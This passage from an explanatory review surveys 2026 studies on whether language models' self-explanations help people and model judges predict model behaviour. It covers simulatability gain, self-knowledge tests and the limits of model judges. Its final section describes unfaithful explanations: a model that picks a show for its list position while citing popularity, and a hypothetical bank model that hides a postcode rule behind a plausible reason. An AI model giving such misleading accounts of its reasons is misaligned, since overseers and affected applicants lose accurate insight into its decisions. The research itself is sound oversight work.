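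The model judges seemed to benefit much more than people did. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to predict, which the researchers scored as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo made predictions for 57% of the questions without an explanation and 91% with one. When it predicted, it was right 84% of the time without the explanation and 88% with it, so most of the gain came from predicting more often. If it had guessed at random between yes and no whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, which is about half the reported gain of 33 points.

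The same explanations can seem useless or very helpful depending on how the test changes the original question. When the change was an added fact, GPT-4.1 predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 83% with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. When the change reversed a premise, the explanations raised its accuracy from 53% to 72%. People, by contrast, gained most from explanations when the change was an added fact.

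An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answer to a changed question only if that answer isn't already obvious and the explanation covers whatever changed. GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley because of their shape, their weight, their purpose and the likely damage. In the changed question, the Oscars had the right size, shape and weight. This removes the objections about shape and weight but leaves those about purpose and damage, so a reader still has to guess which objections mattered.

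### How much of the possible gain explanations deliver

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026) took their changed cases from real data instead of inventing questions. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. In most datasets, the changed case was another record that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Five language models then predicted each of the 18 models' answers to the changed case, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer.

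A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, so the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement. They call the result normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347.

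GPT-5.2's explanations thus produced about a third of the possible improvement. The same gain from a starting accuracy of 50% would have given a score of only 0.19. All 18 models had positive scores, from 0.11 to 0.37. A model that doesn't always give the same answer to the same question can't score 1. The researchers estimated that Qwen3-32B could score at most 0.78, and it scored 0.36.

Results varied by subject, from 0.43 for diabetes to 0.06 for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. On the dilemmas, predictors did worse with some models' explanations than without them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

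Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Roughly 5–15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. "Misleading" may be too strong, because an explanation can meet the definition even if all five predictors would have been wrong without it.

To test whether the explanations contain something that only the model itself could supply, the researchers also replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude emphasised low pay and a junior position. Given a similar employee who had been there longer, GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors foresaw this from GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did from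 Claude's.

In every model family, a model's own explanations scored higher than the substitutes, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outside observer lacks. The effect is small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, which amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in 100. Another model could therefore supply the information behind nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

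The substitute explanations also came from models explaining their own answers, not another model's. The comparison shows that models have different reasons and that their explanations partly reflect those reasons, but not that an observer who had studied GPT-5.2's past answers would have done worse than GPT-5.2 itself.

### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They collected unexpected behaviour from models responding mostly to real users' requests. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names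 "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

An automated investigator ran many such experiments, which produced a set of edits with known effects. A predictor then read the original conversation and judged whether an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate of that behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

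Self-explanations from models that had not been trained to explain themselves did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to explain their behaviour, using tens of thousands of finished investigations. These models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to confident, specific statements that were often wrong. A strong predictor could already work out much from the conversation, so a wrong explanation could make its predictions worse.

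Karvonen and colleagues also ran a stricter test of privileged self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples, about 24,000 in all, to predict which edits would change Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's behaviour. A model with private information about itself should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but in both cases the two did equally well. The researchers note that another team found an advantage for the same pair of models on a narrower task, and suggest that their own more varied task may need more training data before an advantage appears. So far, models have shown a small advantage in predicting their own behaviour over outsiders not trained to predict it, but this test found that the advantage was absent when the outsider had received the same training.

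### Highlights put into words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly right predictions, as a range across the three models.

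| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highlighted evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A plain template that quoted the most important sentence did better than both a more fluent rewording and the reasons models gave after answering. Reasoning text did best, but it may sometimes have given the answer away. In the paper's example of a success, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning text already states that the passage doesn't mention this office, and the model responded that the question had no answer.

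One model's reasoning text also helped GPT-5-mini predict other models' answers. Llama's text added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, most of the useful information was about the task rather than the particular model.

The advantage of reasoning text doesn't hold in general. Chen and colleagues found no substantial difference between reasoning text and reasons given afterwards, and the January study found a slight advantage for reasons given afterwards. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two in Qwen models, the explanations written for users worked better than reasoning text about five times as long.

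### Why the results disagree

The studies asked predictors to do quite different things.

| Study | What the predictor guessed | Effect of untrained self-explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Yes or no to a reworded question | +2 points for people, about +15 or +30 for model judges |
| Mayne and colleagues | Verdict on a similar patient, employee or dilemma | +4 to +11 points |
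| Hong and Roth | Answer to another question on the same passage | +3 to +24 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change odd behaviour | None |

The choice of models probably isn't why Mayne and colleagues' findings differ from those of Karvonen and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, whose explanations had an NSG of 0.29 on the structured cases but didn't help predict odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, but the Gemma models that Mayne and colleagues tested didn't reason step by step either, and most of them scored above 0.33.

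The strength of the predictors affects how much explanations help, but it can't be the only factor. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest predictors gained about five points and the three weakest about eleven. But in Karvonen and colleagues' study, explanations from untrained models did not help even weak predictors.

The difference between the tasks is a more likely cause, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A description of a patient lists perhaps eight features, and the explanation only has to indicate which ones count. In a conversation, the cause of the model's behaviour could be any phrase, or the name of an input in a piece of code. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, which makes a sensible-sounding explanation less likely to name the true cause. Their predictors started with more information because they could read the model's whole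 response, while those of Mayne and colleagues saw little more than a verdict.

Both results can therefore be right. Self-explanations seem informative when a model makes routine judgements from a short list of relevant facts, and much less informative when it does something strange. Arbitrary reasoning is closer to strange behaviour than to routine judgement, so the August result is more relevant to a user who wants to catch arbitrary models.

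### Model judges in place of people

Mayne and colleagues collected about 400,000 pairs of predictions, which would take a person more than three years of full-time work at one minute per pair. Using language models as judges makes it practical to compare many models, subjects and types of explanation, and to detect differences of one or two points. But the results show what helps a language model, which may not be what helps a person.

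Chen and colleagues compared GPT models' judgements of what an explanation implies with people's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50), while GPT-3 scored only 0.34. On a harder task, choosing the better of two replies, people hardly agreed with each other (0.27), so GPT-4's similar score of 0.30 is weak support for using it as a substitute. The researchers also told people to work out what followed logically from the explanation, which leaves less room for people and models to differ than asking for an ordinary guess would.

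The January study left more room for judgement, and agreement was much lower. People made the same yes-or-no prediction as GPT-3.5 Turbo about 60% of the time and as GPT-4.1 about 57% of the time. If both answers were equally common, coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, and 60% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.2. The study doesn't report how often two people agreed with each other, so some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between people. But the model judges gained 15 or 30 points from explanations while the participants gained only two, so the models are a poor guide to how much explanations helped people.

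A model judge may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, judges scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's answers, so they matched at least 40% of its mistakes. Explanations improved scores only slightly. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "professor" and "faculty". Judges' average scores were the same with both methods.

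Hiding the category names, as some studies with people do, created a different problem. Poché and colleagues invented an empty explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which hidden category, for example that "Class 0" meant "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method they tested. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and using tasks that judges can't easily solve themselves. Their judges were fairly small models that did not reason step by step, so stronger models may use explanations better.

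Explanations can also correct mistakes that people may not make. Without explanations, the predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues often expected the model's answer to change when it had stayed the same. One predictor made this mistake in 39% of such cases without explanations and in 20% with them. People who don't tend to make this mistake would not get that part of the benefit. Explanations may also mislead people in different ways. In the January study, one participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a right prediction to a wrong one.

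### Predicting an answer without seeing that its reason is bad

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's behaviour without revealing that the model's real reason is arbitrary. Suppose a bank's language model refuses applicants from certain postcodes and explains that "local employment is unstable". A judge model that reads this will correctly predict that the applicant's neighbour will be refused too, so the explanation scores well. But a loan officer may find the stated reason sensible and never learn that the model refused the applicant because of the postcode alone.

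Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted incomes, misleading explanations were no more common if the changed case differed in race or sex, but were more common if it differed in education. This offers some reassurance that the explanations did not conceal an influence of race or sex, though the models may have made little use of either.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a model's stated reason would have misled a reader. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning text cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity is a sensible reason for choosing a show, but a reader who believed that explanation would have expected the model to keep picking the show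 wherever it appeared on the list.

As with the hospital tag, anyone who can use the model can directly test the reason it gives, so a self-explanation is mainly useful for suggesting what to test. When a single phrase had clearly triggered the behaviour, the models Karvonen and colleagues trained named that phrase more often than untrained models did. The researchers call this result preliminary because the same automated process produced both the training examples and the test. If it holds up, training could make self-explanations better at suggesting what to check, even though strong predictors do worse when they take them at face value.
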